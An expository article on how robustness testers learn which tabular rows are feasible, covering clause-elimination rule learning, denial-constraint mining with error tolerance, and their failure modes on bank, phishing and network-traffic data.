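# Learning feature constraints and data manifolds from tabular data for adversarial examples

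## Why valid table rows have to be inferred from data

Banks, hospitals and security teams base many of their automated decisions on tables. Each row is one record, such as a loan applicant, a patient or a web page, and each column is a feature, such as age or account balance. A classifier assigns each row a label based on its feature values, such as phishing or legitimate, or likely to repay or not. An adversarial example is a row altered, often only slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the hypothetical example of a fraud detector that lets a fraudulent payment through once the amount changes from 100 euros to 101. Researchers look for such rows mostly to measure how well a classifier resists people who want to fool it.

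Early work on adversarial examples concentrated on images, where almost any small change to the pixels still leaves an image. In a table, changing feature values freely can produce an impossible row, such as a five-year-old with a driving licence or a total income that is not the sum of salary and bonus. A classifier's mistake on such a row does little harm, because no real record will contain those values and, as *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) points out, any vigilant system could discard it. A tester therefore needs to know which rows could occur. For most tables nobody has written this down, so the tester has to infer it largely from the table itself.

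### The search for an adversarial example

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, which presents an attack system for neural networks that classify rows, write the search as an optimisation problem. Take a row x with correct label y, a classifier f, and a list δ of changes to the feature values, so that x + δ is the altered row. The task is to find a δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y,  cost(δ) ≤ B,  and x + δ satisfies T.

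The classifier must misclassify the altered row, the alteration must stay within a budget B, and the altered row must satisfy T, a set of constraints on what a row may look like. To cause the misclassification, an attack program usually raises the classifier's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) step by step while keeping to the budget and the constraints. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) formulates its attacks on tables the same way. Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier posed the problem as a minimisation, looking for the smallest change that fools the classifier under the same kinds of limits.

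The budget has to account for features having different units. In the bank-marketing table that Ben-Tov and colleagues use, ages run from 18 to 95 and account balances from −8,019 to 102,127, according to a statistical profile from YData, a maker of data-profiling software. A change of 10 covers 13% of the age range but less than a hundredth of a percent of the balance range. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore divide each numerical change by the range of its feature before they cap the largest one, and they separately try to limit how many features change. They found that changing fewer features also left more rows satisfying their constraints, presumably because it disturbs fewer dependencies. But even a single change can produce an impossible row, so the budget cannot replace T.

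### Structure and relation constraints

The structure constraints in T, which limit the type, range and encoding of individual features, are easy to obtain because whoever built the features chose them and can list them. Age, for example, is a whole number between 0 and about 120. A category such as marital status is often one-hot encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the value that applies, so a list containing two 1s or a 0.5 has no meaning. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that counts a row as invalid if a one-hot entry is neither 0 nor 1, or if a category has no active entry or more than one, but a row can pass all of these tests and still be impossible.

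The tests miss relation constraints, which link the values of two or more features. The bank-marketing table has 45,211 rows, and the classifier predicts whether a client will buy a service. One column counts the bank's earlier contacts with the client. Another gives the outcome of the previous campaign as success, failure, other or unknown. A client whom the bank never contacted before should have the outcome "unknown". One actual row describes a single 34-year-old administrator with secondary education, a balance of 557, no earlier contacts and an unknown outcome. If the outcome is changed to "success", the new value is a legitimate category, the encoding is correct and only one feature has changed, but the row is impossible because the previous campaign never reached this client.

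This rule does not hold exactly in reverse. YData counts 36,954 rows with no earlier contact and 36,959 with an unknown outcome, so at least five clients have an unknown outcome although the bank had contacted them before. Ben-Tov and colleagues also list the reverse direction, with compliance of 100.0%, but five exceptions in a table of this size are too few to change the rounded figure.

Other domains have their own rules. Sheatsley and colleagues give the example of TCP flags, which are settings in one internet protocol and make no sense in traffic that uses another, UDP. In the phishing data of Ben-Tov and colleagues, a page whose links are all empty cannot also have 20% of its links leading to other sites. An expert can write down some of these rules, but *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* describes relation constraints as difficult to specify. Consistent with this, only 28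 of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed enforce any relation between features, while 38 enforce structure constraints. Of those 28, 14 use handwritten rules, 5 extract rules automatically, and 13 rely on a method, usually a generative model, that should preserve the relations without stating them (a few studies combine approaches).

Many studies also freeze features that an attacker cannot alter, such as date of birth. This restricts what the attacker can change, not which rows are valid, because a client could have a different date of birth.

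### Feature space and problem space

A table row can be internally consistent even if no real object matches it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), which studies malicious Android apps, calls the set of real objects (apps, documents, web pages) the problem space and the set of lists of feature values the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its row, x = φ(z). This mapping usually has no inverse, because several objects may share one row and some rows correspond to no object. An attack in feature space therefore produces only a row, and the attacker still has to build an object that maps to it.

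Ben-Tov and colleagues tried by hand to turn altered rows into real pages, using 11 phishing pages found in the wild. For one page, the altered row had a web address with one more character and one fewer digit, and a function for sending form data by email. They put the email function in a part of the script that never runs, and the page looked the same and escaped detection. They could not turn some of the other rows into pages. At best they disguised about 55% of the 11 pages, and projecting rows onto their mined constraints gave no improvement over a variant of the attack that ignored those constraints and only kept the number of changed features small. The mined set lacked some of the subtler dependencies, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of link.

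A bank record is itself mostly a list of values, so the gap between row and object is narrower. Even if a changed row is feasible, its original label may no longer be right. An applicant who goes from employed to unemployed is still a possible applicant, but refusing the loan may now be correct.

### Too loose and too strict

The true feasible set, F, is the set of all rows that could occur in the domain. Ideally T would describe exactly F, but in practice the tester has a learned feasible set, L, which contains the rows accepted by rules or a model inferred from data. L is too loose if it admits many impossible rows (L∖F) and too strict if it rejects many possible ones (F∖L). It is sound if it admits no impossible row (L ⊆ F) and complete if it admits every possible row (F ⊆ L).

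Either property is trivial to achieve alone. With no constraints, L contains every conceivable row and is perfectly complete. If L rejects every row, it is perfectly sound because it contains no impossible ones. L is also sound if it accepts only the training rows, provided the data are clean. But then, as Sheatsley and colleagues observe, the only "adversarial examples" left are training rows that the classifier already gets wrong, and these can be found without an attack.

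The two errors bias a robustness test in opposite directions. Suppose the search finds an adversarial example whenever L contains one within budget. If L is complete, it contains every genuine adversarial example, so the measured share of rows that the attack defeats is at least the true share, and the test may overstate the danger but won't understate it. If L is sound, the measured share is at most the true one, and the classifier may score well only because L left out the rows that would have fooled it. L usually has both faults, in which case neither bound is guaranteed. Real searches also miss some examples, which lowers the measured share further. Sheatsley and colleagues chose the most permissive rules they could learn, to model what they call the worst-case adversary, the one with the fewest restrictions. That seems sensible for a security test, although it counts some attacks that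 could never happen.

### Learning from valid rows only

An algorithm that learns to separate two classes usually gets examples of both, but here it gets examples only of valid rows. A customer table, for instance, has no records of impossible customers. If L rejects a new row from the same source, either L is too strict or the row contains a mistake. No new valid row can show that L is too loose, so detecting that error requires knowledge from outside the table.

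A combination that never appears in a table is also ambiguous, because its count is zero whether it could not occur or just happened not to. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021) calls impossible combinations, such as a three-year-old at secondary school, structural zeros, and possible but missing ones random zeros. Researchers who build synthetic populations for transport planning call random zeros sampling zeros. *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq, 2026) gives a child with a driver's licence as an example of a structural zero.

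Samples very often miss possible combinations of feature values. Tang, Lu and Feng (2025), in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, pooled South Korean travel surveys into a table of 1,066,319 people with 13 features and drew a 5% sample from it. The full table contained 264,005 distinct combinations of values. The sample contained 30,820 of them, or 11.67%, which covered 56.35% of the people in the full table. A learner that treated every combination missing from the sample as impossible would have ruled out nearly 44% of those people.

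The full table has the same problem on a larger scale. Its 13 features have 70 categories between them, which makes about 197 million conceivable combinations, and a million people can fill only a small fraction of them. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) notes that the data needed to cover the space evenly grow exponentially with the number of features. Tang and colleagues nevertheless count any generated row outside the full table as impossible. Their model, which learns from the sample and then generates new rows, covered 83.8% of the people and placed 81.1% of its rows inside the table. An earlier model placed 89.2% inside but covered only 74.1% of the people. Abbasi and colleagues describe the same tradeoff, in which a model that tries to generate unseen valid combinations risks producing impossible ones. Some of the rows that Tang and colleagues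 count as impossible probably describe people whom the surveys missed.

Experts can also mistake uncommon rows for invalid ones. One hand-written rule for the bank table requires every student to be single and no older than 35. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that 99.8% of rows comply, which leaves about 90 exceptions. Only students can break the rule, and YData's counts allow for at most 1,226 students, so the exceptions would be about 7% of students or more. Married students and 40-year-old students are uncommon but valid, so an L that excludes them is too strict.

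### Density and the data manifold

With continuous features, a row's absence from the data is even weaker evidence that it is invalid, because almost every exact combination of values is absent. The number of rows nearby is more informative. A probability density p(x) is high where rows are concentrated and low where they are scarce, and its integral over a region is the probability that a row falls there. Researchers mostly work with log p(x), the row's log-likelihood under a model, which is easier to compute with when p(x) is a product of many small numbers. Choosing a cut-off τ turns a density estimate into a learned feasible set L, which contains the rows with log p(x) ≥ τ. A higher τ makes L stricter.

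The number of real rows near a given row does not determine whether that row is possible. Suppose that total income always equals salary plus bonus. Any two of these columns then determine the third, so all real rows lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. The region where real rows lie, usually of fewer dimensions than there are features, is called the data manifold. It may be curved, and noisy rows lie near it rather than exactly on it. A row with salary 50, bonus 20 and total income 60 is close to the plane and each of its values is ordinary, but the total is wrong. *From Deep Generative Models (DGMs) to Constrained Deep Generative Models (C-DGMs)*, a blog post about tests on six real datasets, reports that models trained to imitate the data broke known rules in up to 95 to 100% of the rows they generated for some datasets.

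Researchers have four broad ways of learning L. Rule mining searches the table for logical statements that all or nearly all rows satisfy, and L consists of the rows that obey them. Density estimation accepts a row if it is likely enough under a model of the data. Dependency-based methods learn how some columns vary with others and reject or repair rows whose values do not fit together. A generative model learns to turn points in a compact numerical space, the latent space, into rows, so an attacker can search that space and treat the resulting rows as feasible.

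## Learning logical rules that every observed row satisfies

The simplest way to learn rules from valid rows is by elimination. A program lists every rule of some chosen form and deletes each one that any row breaks. The remaining rules hold for the whole table and define L. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave this algorithm for yes/no features and proved how many rows it needs. Sheatsley and colleagues adapted it to categories and continuous numbers to keep their attacks on network-traffic and web-page classifiers within the learned rules. The method needs no examples of invalid rows, as the survey *Learning Constraints from Examples* (De Raedt, Passerini and Teso, 2018) notes, but it assumes that the data contain no errors.

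### Valiant's algorithm

Valiant's rules are clauses, which are lists of conditions joined by "or". A row satisfies a clause if at least one of the conditions holds. For example, the rule that only TCP traffic can carry TCP flags becomes "the protocol is TCP, or there are no TCP flags". Valiant capped the number of conditions in a clause, which keeps the number of candidate clauses manageable. Ten yes/no features give 200 clauses with one or two conditions, leaving out those that are true of every possible row, such as "TCP or not TCP".

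Suppose some set of clauses within the cap describes the true feasible set F exactly. No valid row breaks these clauses, so the algorithm never deletes them. L is therefore sound at every stage, meaning that it contains no impossible rows. L starts empty because the candidates contradict one another.

L becomes more complete as rows arrive. If L wrongly rejects a valid row, that row must break at least one remaining clause, so when the row turns up in the data the algorithm deletes something. With S candidates this can happen at most S times. Valiant used this limit to show that

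2h(S + ln h)

independently drawn rows are enough. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, L will then reject no more than a share 1/h of new valid rows from the same source. For the 200 clauses above and h = 100, that comes to about 41,000 rows.

This guarantee weights rows by how often they occur. A possible row that occurs once in ten million hardly affects the share, so L may well reject it, even though an attacker can choose that row.

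### Clauses for tables

In the version by Sheatsley and colleagues, each condition names a feature and a set of values, such as "the service is DNS or NTP". Each clause contains one condition for every feature in the table:

x₁ ∈ S₁ or x₂ ∈ S₂ or … or xₙ ∈ Sₙ.

The set Sᵢ must contain some but not all values of feature i. An empty set would make the condition impossible to meet, and a complete set would make the whole clause true of every row. A clause excludes a row only if the row fails all n conditions.

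Here, k is the largest number of values that a set may contain. Valiant uses k for the number of conditions in a clause, which in this setting is always n, whatever k is.

A small k makes the rules permissive because fewer clauses are kept. A clause with small sets is hard to satisfy, so it excludes many rows. The data are likely to include at least one of those rows, and a single one is enough to delete the clause. Clauses with larger sets exclude fewer rows and are kept more often.

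### Protocols and services

Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate the method with two features of network traffic. The protocol is TCP or UDP, and the service is SSH (remote login), DNS (looking up internet addresses) or NTP (setting clocks). In the example SSH uses only TCP, NTP uses only UDP, and DNS uses both. The data contain all four possible rows: TCP-SSH, TCP-DNS, UDP-DNS and UDP-NTP. The two impossible rows are UDP-SSH and TCP-NTP.

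A protocol set can hold only one value, because two would be the complete set. A service set can hold one or two values, which gives twelve candidates.

| Clause | Size of service set | Rows it excludes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, or SSH | 1 | UDP-DNS, UDP-NTP | deleted |
| TCP, or DNS | 1 | UDP-SSH, UDP-NTP | deleted |
| TCP, or NTP | 1 | UDP-SSH, UDP-DNS | deleted |
| UDP, or SSH | 1 | TCP-DNS, TCP-NTP | deleted |
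| UDP, or DNS | 1 | TCP-SSH, TCP-NTP | deleted |
| UDP, or NTP | 1 | TCP-SSH, TCP-DNS | deleted |
| TCP, or SSH or DNS | 2 | UDP-NTP | deleted |
| TCP, or SSH or NTP | 2 | UDP-DNS | deleted |
| TCP, or DNS or NTP | 2 | UDP-SSH | kept |
| UDP, or SSH or DNS | 2 | TCP-NTP | kept |
| UDP, or SSH or NTP | 2 | TCP-DNS | deleted |
| UDP, or DNS or NTP | 2 | TCP-SSH | deleted |

With k = 1, the program considers only the first six clauses. Each clause fails on at least one row in the data, so the program keeps none and all six conceivable rows pass. L is too loose because it admits the impossible rows UDP-SSH and TCP-NTP. With k = 2, the program considers all twelve clauses and keeps two, which exclude exactly those two rows, so L equals F.

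A short recording could easily lack TCP-DNS, because most DNS traffic uses UDP. With k = 1, the clause "UDP, or SSH" would then survive, because TCP-DNS was the only row that broke it. L would be too strict, because it wrongly rejects TCP-DNS, and still too loose, because UDP-SSH satisfies the clause. With k = 2, L would shrink to the three rows left in the data.

Even in this small example, the true feasible set is debatable, because Sheatsley and colleagues say elsewhere in the same paper that NTP can run over both protocols.

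### Why the largest k memorises the data

The example worked at k = 2 only because the data contained every possible row. When k takes its largest value, L always equals the set of rows in the data. For any conceivable row v, there is a clause in which each set Sᵢ contains every value of feature i except vᵢ. Only v fails all of the clause's conditions, so the clause excludes only v. If v is in the data, the algorithm deletes the clause. Otherwise, no row in the data breaks the clause, so the algorithm keeps it and L excludes v. L contains every row in the data, because the algorithm deletes every clause that any of those rows breaks. Looking a row up in the table gives the same answer without any mining.

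Between the extremes, L shrinks as k grows. If a surviving clause with sets of size k rejects a row v, we can add one value other than v's own to each set. The new clause is easier to satisfy, so every row in the data still satisfies it and it survives too. It also still rejects v, because v fails every condition. The rules at k + 1 therefore reject every row that the rules at k reject, provided that each feature has a spare value to add.

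Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate the steps on a grid of 16 possible rows, each pairing a letter from A to D with a number from 1 to 4. The data contain A4, B4, C4 and D1. With k = 1, one clause remains, "D, or 4", and seven rows satisfy it. With k = 2, five rows pass, and with k = 3, only the four observed rows do.

### Why Sheatsley and colleagues chose k = 1

L is largest at k = 1, so Sheatsley and colleagues used this setting to represent their worst-case adversary. They describe it as giving up some soundness for rules that generalise to unseen rows. But this adversary is the least constrained only among those that obey rules learned in this way. A real attacker could have sent DNS traffic over TCP, which violates the clause "UDP, or SSH" that survived at k = 1.

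Valiant's guarantees apply only in part. The guarantee of soundness fails because clauses with single-valued sets may not be able to express the true rules, as in the protocol example. The limit on wrong rejections still applies, since it depends only on the number of candidates. NSL-KDD, the network-traffic data in the experiments, gave roughly 10,000 candidates. For h = 100, the formula requires two million rows, but the data had about 150,000. However, the formula covers the worst case, and the rules rejected far fewer unseen rows than it allows.

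k = 1 is also less permissive than it sounds when features have few values. A feature with two values allows only sets of size one, so its maximum k is 1. In a table with only yes/no features, k = 1 memorises the data.

NSL-KDD comes close to this case. The experiments used 11 of its features, which had only about 10,000 possible combinations of values after binning. If each feature had at least two values, at least seven of the 11 had exactly two. The learned rules exclude any combination of values for these seven features that is absent from the data, even if it is missing only by chance.

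Setting k = 1 also keeps the number of clauses manageable. A table with 11 features of four values each has about 4.2 million clauses if each set holds one value, and about 4 trillion if sets may hold one, two or three. Ben-Tov and colleagues, who ran the same method as a baseline for their own rules, set k = 1 too and describe larger values as practically intractable.

### Binning continuous features

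A continuous feature may have nearly as many different values as the table has rows, which would make the list of candidates enormous. It would also make the rules useless, because a new row would rarely repeat an old value exactly. The program therefore groups each continuous feature's values into a few bins and treats each bin as a category. A condition can then require that a value lies between 0.25 and 0.50, or between 0.75 and 1.00.

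Sheatsley and colleagues formed the bins with OPTICS, an algorithm that finds clusters of closely spaced values. They chose it partly because the user does not have to set the number of clusters, which would require some knowledge of the rules before learning them. Clusters can have gaps between them. Internet packet sizes, for instance, are mostly either small or large, and the rules can exclude the empty range between the two groups, on the unproven assumption that values missing from the data cannot occur.

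Ben-Tov and colleagues used k-means instead, which divides the values into a chosen number of groups, each around its own average. They used four bins per continuous feature for the bank-marketing and census tables and six for the phishing data, and found that this worked better than OPTICS.

With either method, the rules cannot separate values that fall in the same bin. If 60 and 70 share a bin, the row with salary 50, bonus 20 and total income 60 is identical to the correct row after binning, so no clause can reject it. Adversarial changes are often about this size. With four bins, the average bin covers a quarter of a feature's range, whereas the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues moves a number by at most a thirtieth of the range before it repairs the row. Many such changes stay within one bin, so the rules accept them even if they break an exact relation.

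### Running time

The program checks each candidate against each row, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of rows times the number of candidates. At k = 1, the number of candidates is the product of the number of values each feature has. Doubling the rows at most doubles the time, but adding just one yes/no feature also doubles it, and adding ten multiplies it by 1,024.

Sheatsley and colleagues therefore cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, relying on earlier work that had found many of the features redundant. Learning the rules then took 180 seconds. With all 41 features, it would have taken about 6,000 years, even if each of the other 30 had only two values. The phishing data, with 10,000 rows and 10 of the original 48 features, took 7 seconds. A newer network traffic dataset with 2.5 million rows, also reduced to fewer features, took 76 minutes.

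These times exclude the binning, which was much slower. OPTICS compared every pair of values, so its time grew with the square of the number of rows. With binning, the whole process took just over three days for NSL-KDD and about one day for the phishing data. Sampling would have shortened the binning, since a random 1% of the NSL-KDD rows was enough to find 16 of its 18 clusters consistently.

Cutting features prevents the program from learning rules about them. The 11 features kept from NSL-KDD include neither the protocol nor the service, so the experiments could not have produced the rules in the worked example. Cutting features also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

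De Raedt and colleagues describe a shortcut used in extensions of Valiant's algorithm. If a row breaks a clause, it also breaks every clause made from a subset of its conditions, so the program can delete those clauses without testing them. The shortcut does not help at k = 1, because every clause then has one single-valued condition per feature and none contains another.

### What the programs learned

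Sheatsley and colleagues learned 5,330 clauses from the full NSL-KDD dataset, about half of the candidates, and 1,995 from the full phishing dataset, about a quarter of the candidates. Ben-Tov and colleagues obtained about 51,000 clauses for the bank-marketing table.

The clause counts greatly overstate the number of separate rules. Since every clause must mention every feature, a rule about two features becomes many clauses, one for each combination of values in the other features. Suppose every row has either value a in a feature with five possible values or value b in a feature with two. In a table with 10,000 candidate clauses, this one rule accounts for 1,000 of them. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025), which also learns rules from records of network traffic, notes that learning a minimal set of rules is NP-complete, so no known method finds the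 shortest equivalent list quickly in every case.

To check whether the learned clauses made sense, Sheatsley and colleagues wrote down rules they expected from network protocols and earlier expert work, then tested whether the clauses enforced them. One rule was that a connection refused by the other side must have sent zero bytes, because NSL-KDD counts bytes only after the opening handshake. Another was that "land" packets, whose source and destination have the same address and port, never get a reply. The clauses enforced both rules. This kind of test can confirm rules an expert already expects, but it is not designed to find false clauses.

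They also found a more doubtful rule, that failed handshakes with a particular service are spread over many destination machines. Almost all connections with this pattern came from probe attacks, in which an intruder tries one machine after another to find out which services are running. The rule describes how the intruders in this dataset behaved, but the protocol does not stop an intruder from sending all the failed connections to one machine. If L includes the rule, a robustness test will leave out attackers who behave differently from those in the data, although they may be the most important ones to test against.

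More data would remove some of these accidental rules. Sheatsley and colleagues learned 5,874 clauses for NSL-KDD and 2,143 for phishing from the training rows alone. With the bins unchanged, the test rows broke 544 of the NSL-KDD clauses (about 9%) and 148 of the phishing clauses (about 7%).

An expert could also correct the rules directly. De Raedt and colleagues describe a program that constructs a row that breaks one rule and satisfies all the others. A person then judges whether such a row could exist, and if it could, the program deletes the rule. An expert shown TCP-DNS would say it is possible, so the program would delete the wrong clause "UDP, or SSH". But the same clause excludes TCP-NTP, and an expert shown that row instead would say it is impossible, so the clause would stay. With thousands of clauses, the expert would also have to answer thousands of questions.

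### A single corrupt row

L becomes too strict when valid rows are missing from the data, and too loose when the data contains corrupt rows. If one UDP-SSH row enters the protocol data through a recording error, the algorithm at k = 2 deletes the clause "TCP, or DNS or NTP", and L then accepts UDP-SSH. The algorithm doesn't consider how many rows satisfy a rule, so it treats a rule that ten million rows satisfy and one row breaks the same as a rule that half the rows break. One reason Ben-Tov and colleagues give for not relying on the method is that a few noisy rows can remove valuable rules.

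Long clauses limit the damage somewhat. Suppose a table records each packet's protocol, whether it has TCP flags, and whether it is small or large, and one corrupt row shows a small UDP packet with TCP flags. That row deletes Valiant's short clause "TCP, or no flags", and there may be no clause left that rejects small or large UDP packets with flags. If each clause has a condition for every feature, the row deletes "TCP, or no flags, or large", but "TCP, or no flags, or small" survives and still rejects large UDP packets with flags. A second corrupt row showing a large UDP packet with flags would delete that clause too.

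Rows that were once correct can cause the same trouble. If a service stops supporting a protocol, the program will already have deleted the clause that is now true because old rows broke it, and new rows can only cause more deletions. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest recording which clauses each row caused the program to delete. Once somebody identifies a row as out of date, the program can restore those clauses, except any that other rows also break. This would also work for corrupt rows, once somebody finds them.

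The alternative is to accept rules that a few rows violate. For example, in *What Are the Rules?*, Wiegand, Klakow and Vreeken (2024) look for the constraints that compress the data best. They found this approach more robust to noise than earlier methods on benchmark problems from constraint programming and planning.

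## Mining rules that tolerate exceptions

Database researchers have built programs that keep a rule if exceptions to it are rare enough, so a few corrupt rows don't cause a rule to be discarded. Rules kept this way are called soft constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the rules for their attacks from one of these programs, but first had to convert them into rules about a single row because the originals compare two rows at a time.

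### Denial constraints

The programs mine denial constraints. A denial constraint names conditions that may not all hold together for a pair of rows:

for all different rows x and x′: not (P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₘ).

Each condition P, which database researchers call a predicate, compares two values using =, ≠, <, ≤, > or ≥. Usually one value comes from x and the other from x′, but both may come from the same row, and one may be a constant. Chu, Ilyas and Papotti (2013), in *Discovering Denial Constraints*, give examples from US tax records:

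not (x.zip = x′.zip and x.state ≠ x′.state)

not (x.state = x′.state and x.salary < x′.salary and x.rate > x′.rate)

Under the zip rule, two people with the same zip code must live in the same state. This is a functional dependency, where the value of one feature determines the value of another. The salary rule is an order relation. Within a state, a person who earns less cannot pay a higher tax rate. A rule about one row can take the same form, such as "not (x.city = Denver and x.state ≠ Colorado)", which requires everyone in Denver to live in Colorado.

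A denial constraint is also a clause, since "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A, or not B". But Valiant's clauses refer to particular values, so matching the single denial constraint would take at least one clause for every zip code.

### From pairs of rows to rules

Chu and colleagues wrote a program called FASTDC that finds all the denial constraints a table satisfies. A bank table with 100 clients and two features shows how it works. The features are the number of earlier contacts, called "previous", and the outcome of the last campaign. Ninety clients have previous = 0 and an unknown outcome. The other ten have previous = 1, and the campaign succeeded with five and failed with five.

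The program first lists the conditions a rule may contain, called the predicate space. It uses = and ≠ for categories and adds the four order comparisons for numbers. Without the order comparisons, this table has four conditions: same previous, different previous, same outcome and different outcome.

For each of the 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of rows, the program then records which conditions the pair satisfies. This record is called the pair's evidence.

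| Previous | Outcome | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | 8,050 |
| same | different | 50 |
| different | different | 1,800 |
| different | same | 0 |

The 50 pairs in the second line each combine a success with a failure (5 × 5 pairs, counted in both orders).

A pair obeys a rule if it satisfies the opposite of at least one of the rule's conditions. FASTDC therefore searches for covers, which are sets of conditions that share at least one member with the evidence of every pair. Replacing each condition in a cover with its opposite gives a rule that no pair breaks. In the bank table, "same previous" and "different outcome" form a cover because every pair satisfies at least one of them. The resulting rule forbids two clients with the same outcome from having different values of previous, so the outcome determines the number of contacts. FASTDC keeps only minimal covers, which stop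 being covers if any condition is removed, because extra conditions would make the rule weaker.

This rule holds for all 9,900 pairs, but only by accident. A larger table would include failures among clients contacted once and among clients contacted twice.

The reverse rule, under which previous determines the outcome, forbids pairs with the same previous and different outcomes. Fifty pairs break it, so FASTDC rejects it. Chu and colleagues also wrote an approximate version, A-FASTDC, which accepts a rule if

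number of violating ordered pairs ≤ ε · n(n − 1),

where n is the number of rows and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 1%, the limit for this table is 99 pairs. The 50 violations amount to 0.5%, so the program keeps the rule.

A tester needs the rule that clients with previous = 0 must have an unknown outcome, and neither of these rules is quite that. Another extension of FASTDC can find it by adding constants such as "previous = 0" to the predicate space. To limit the number of constants, it considers only combinations that are frequent enough in the table. However, it accepts a rule made entirely of constants only if no row breaks it, so a single typing error would remove the rule.

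### Where the computation explodes

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rows, so the 45,211 rows of the real bank-marketing table make about two billion ordered pairs. Chu and colleagues needed more than 20 hours on 20 machines to mine a million tax records.

The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of columns. If a rule may compare any two values in a pair of rows, a table with m columns has 6 · 2m · (2m − 1) conditions, and any subset of them is a candidate rule. The tax table has 15 columns, which gives 5,220 conditions and 2⁵²²⁰ candidates. Chu and colleagues therefore compared different columns only if they had enough values in common or had averages of similar size. In their largest test, this left 50 conditions for 13 columns, which still gives about a quadrillion candidates.

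FASTDC avoids checking most of these subsets. It builds covers one condition at a time, starting with the condition that accounts for the most evidence, and abandons a branch once it contains a cover already found. The running time still rose exponentially with the number of conditions. A stock-price table with 82 conditions took about 10 hours on one machine, while a hospital table of similar length with 34 conditions took two hours.

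Later programs sped up individual steps. DCFinder, from Pena, de Almeida and Naumann's *Discovery of Approximate (and Exact) Denial Constraints* (2019), indexes the rows that share each value and takes advantage of some conditions holding for far fewer pairs than others. ADCMiner, from *Approximate Denial Constraints* (2020), lets the user choose how to measure violations and searches for minimal covers that miss no more than the permitted amount. Xiao, Tan and colleagues introduced FastADC, the program that Ben-Tov and colleagues used, in *Fast Approximate Denial Constraint Discovery* (2022). It first builds a condensed form of the evidence. On average, it ran about eight times as fast as two earlier programs. When new rows are added to a table, *EviDC* (2026) builds evidence for the pairs they affect and repairs the rules that no longer hold, instead of mining the whole table again.

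These improvements did not remove the underlying growth. *LIMA* (Martin, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing programs fail on tables with more than 25 columns. Its program, also called LIMA, uses a random sample of pairs to estimate how often each combination of conditions occurs. It needs a larger sample when the tolerance is smaller, but not when the table is longer. It also extends a combination only if there is evidence that its conditions are related, which leaves far fewer candidates.

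### What a tolerance of 1% lets in

There is a strong case for tolerating some exceptions. Suppose city determines state in a tax table, except that someone entered the wrong state for one person. A program that allows no exceptions will reject this rule, but it may accept a longer one that forbids two people from having the same city, the same first name and different states. No pair breaks the longer rule if nobody else in that city shares the person's first name. The longer rule will miss most of the errors that the original would have caught, because it only compares people who share a first name, which is irrelevant to their state.

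One corrupt row belongs to 2(n − 1) of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of rows, a share of 2/n. With a 1% tolerance, 226 corrupt rows in a table the size of the bank-marketing data therefore cannot cause a true rule to be rejected, whatever they contain.

Ben-Tov and colleagues set the tolerance at 1%, far above the one to nine millionths that Chu and colleagues tested on tables of 10,000 rows with added errors. In a table of that size, a tolerance of four millionths lets about 400 pairs of rows break a rule, while 1% lets a million pairs break it. Chu and colleagues had already found that too high a tolerance replaces true rules with shorter, false ones. In their hospital data, for example, the provider's number determines its phone number. At a high tolerance, the program instead reports that no two rows share a provider number, because few pairs do.

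Martin, de Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why False Denial Constraints are Discovered*, explain such errors by treating the conditions as independent events. In the tax data, two randomly chosen people live in the same state 1.9% of the time and differ in gender about half the time. If state and gender are unrelated, about 0.9% of pairs will have the same state and different genders. This is below 1%, so the program accepts the rule that a person's state determines their gender. It also accepts the rule that no two people share a zip code, since only 0.0045% of pairs do.

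Exact mining can produce false rules in the same way, but they are longer. The program can add unrelated conditions until the combination is so rare that no pair of records in the table happens to satisfy it. One such rule for 15,000 tax records involved phone number, city, marital status and several other features. Martin and colleagues calculated that even if the conditions were independent, there was a 51% chance that no pair would break the rule.

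Martin and colleagues ran five programs, including FASTDC, DCFinder, ADCMiner and FastADC, on six datasets and compared the results with rules that experts had written or checked. The expert set rarely contained more than 5% of the mined rules. Some of the remaining rules were true ones the experts had missed, but Martin and colleagues judged that most were false.

One proposed test keeps a rule only if its conditions depend on one another, so that removing any of them changes how often some of the others hold. In most cases, the test removed more than 95% of the rules outside the expert set. It removed none of the expert rules that the programs had found.

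The test would not help with the 100 bank clients. Overall, 18.7% of pairs have different outcomes, but only 0.6% of pairs with the same value of `previous` do. The two conditions clearly depend on each other, so the rule that `previous` determines the outcome passes the test, even though it is wrong for every client the bank contacted.

### Fixing one of the two rows

An attack program has to decide whether one altered row is possible, but a denial constraint usually applies to two rows, x and x′. Ben-Tov and colleagues substitute the altered row for x and a training row for x′. The values of x′ are then constants, so the constraint becomes a rule about x alone.

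For the 100 clients, the rule on pairs is

not (x.previous = x′.previous and x.outcome ≠ x′.outcome).

If x′ is a client with previous = 0, it becomes

not (x.previous = 0 and x.outcome ≠ unknown),

which is the rule the tester wanted. If x′ is one of the successes, it becomes

not (x.previous = 1 and x.outcome ≠ success),

which wrongly forbids the five failures. Using both a success and a failure as fixed rows would exclude all ten contacted clients, because no outcome is both. The same soft rule can therefore make L accurate or much too strict, depending on the choice of x′.

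A false uniqueness rule makes L reject even the fixed row x′, which is in the data. If x′ has zip code 25813, the rule "no two people share a zip code" becomes "nobody has zip code 25813", which x′ violates.

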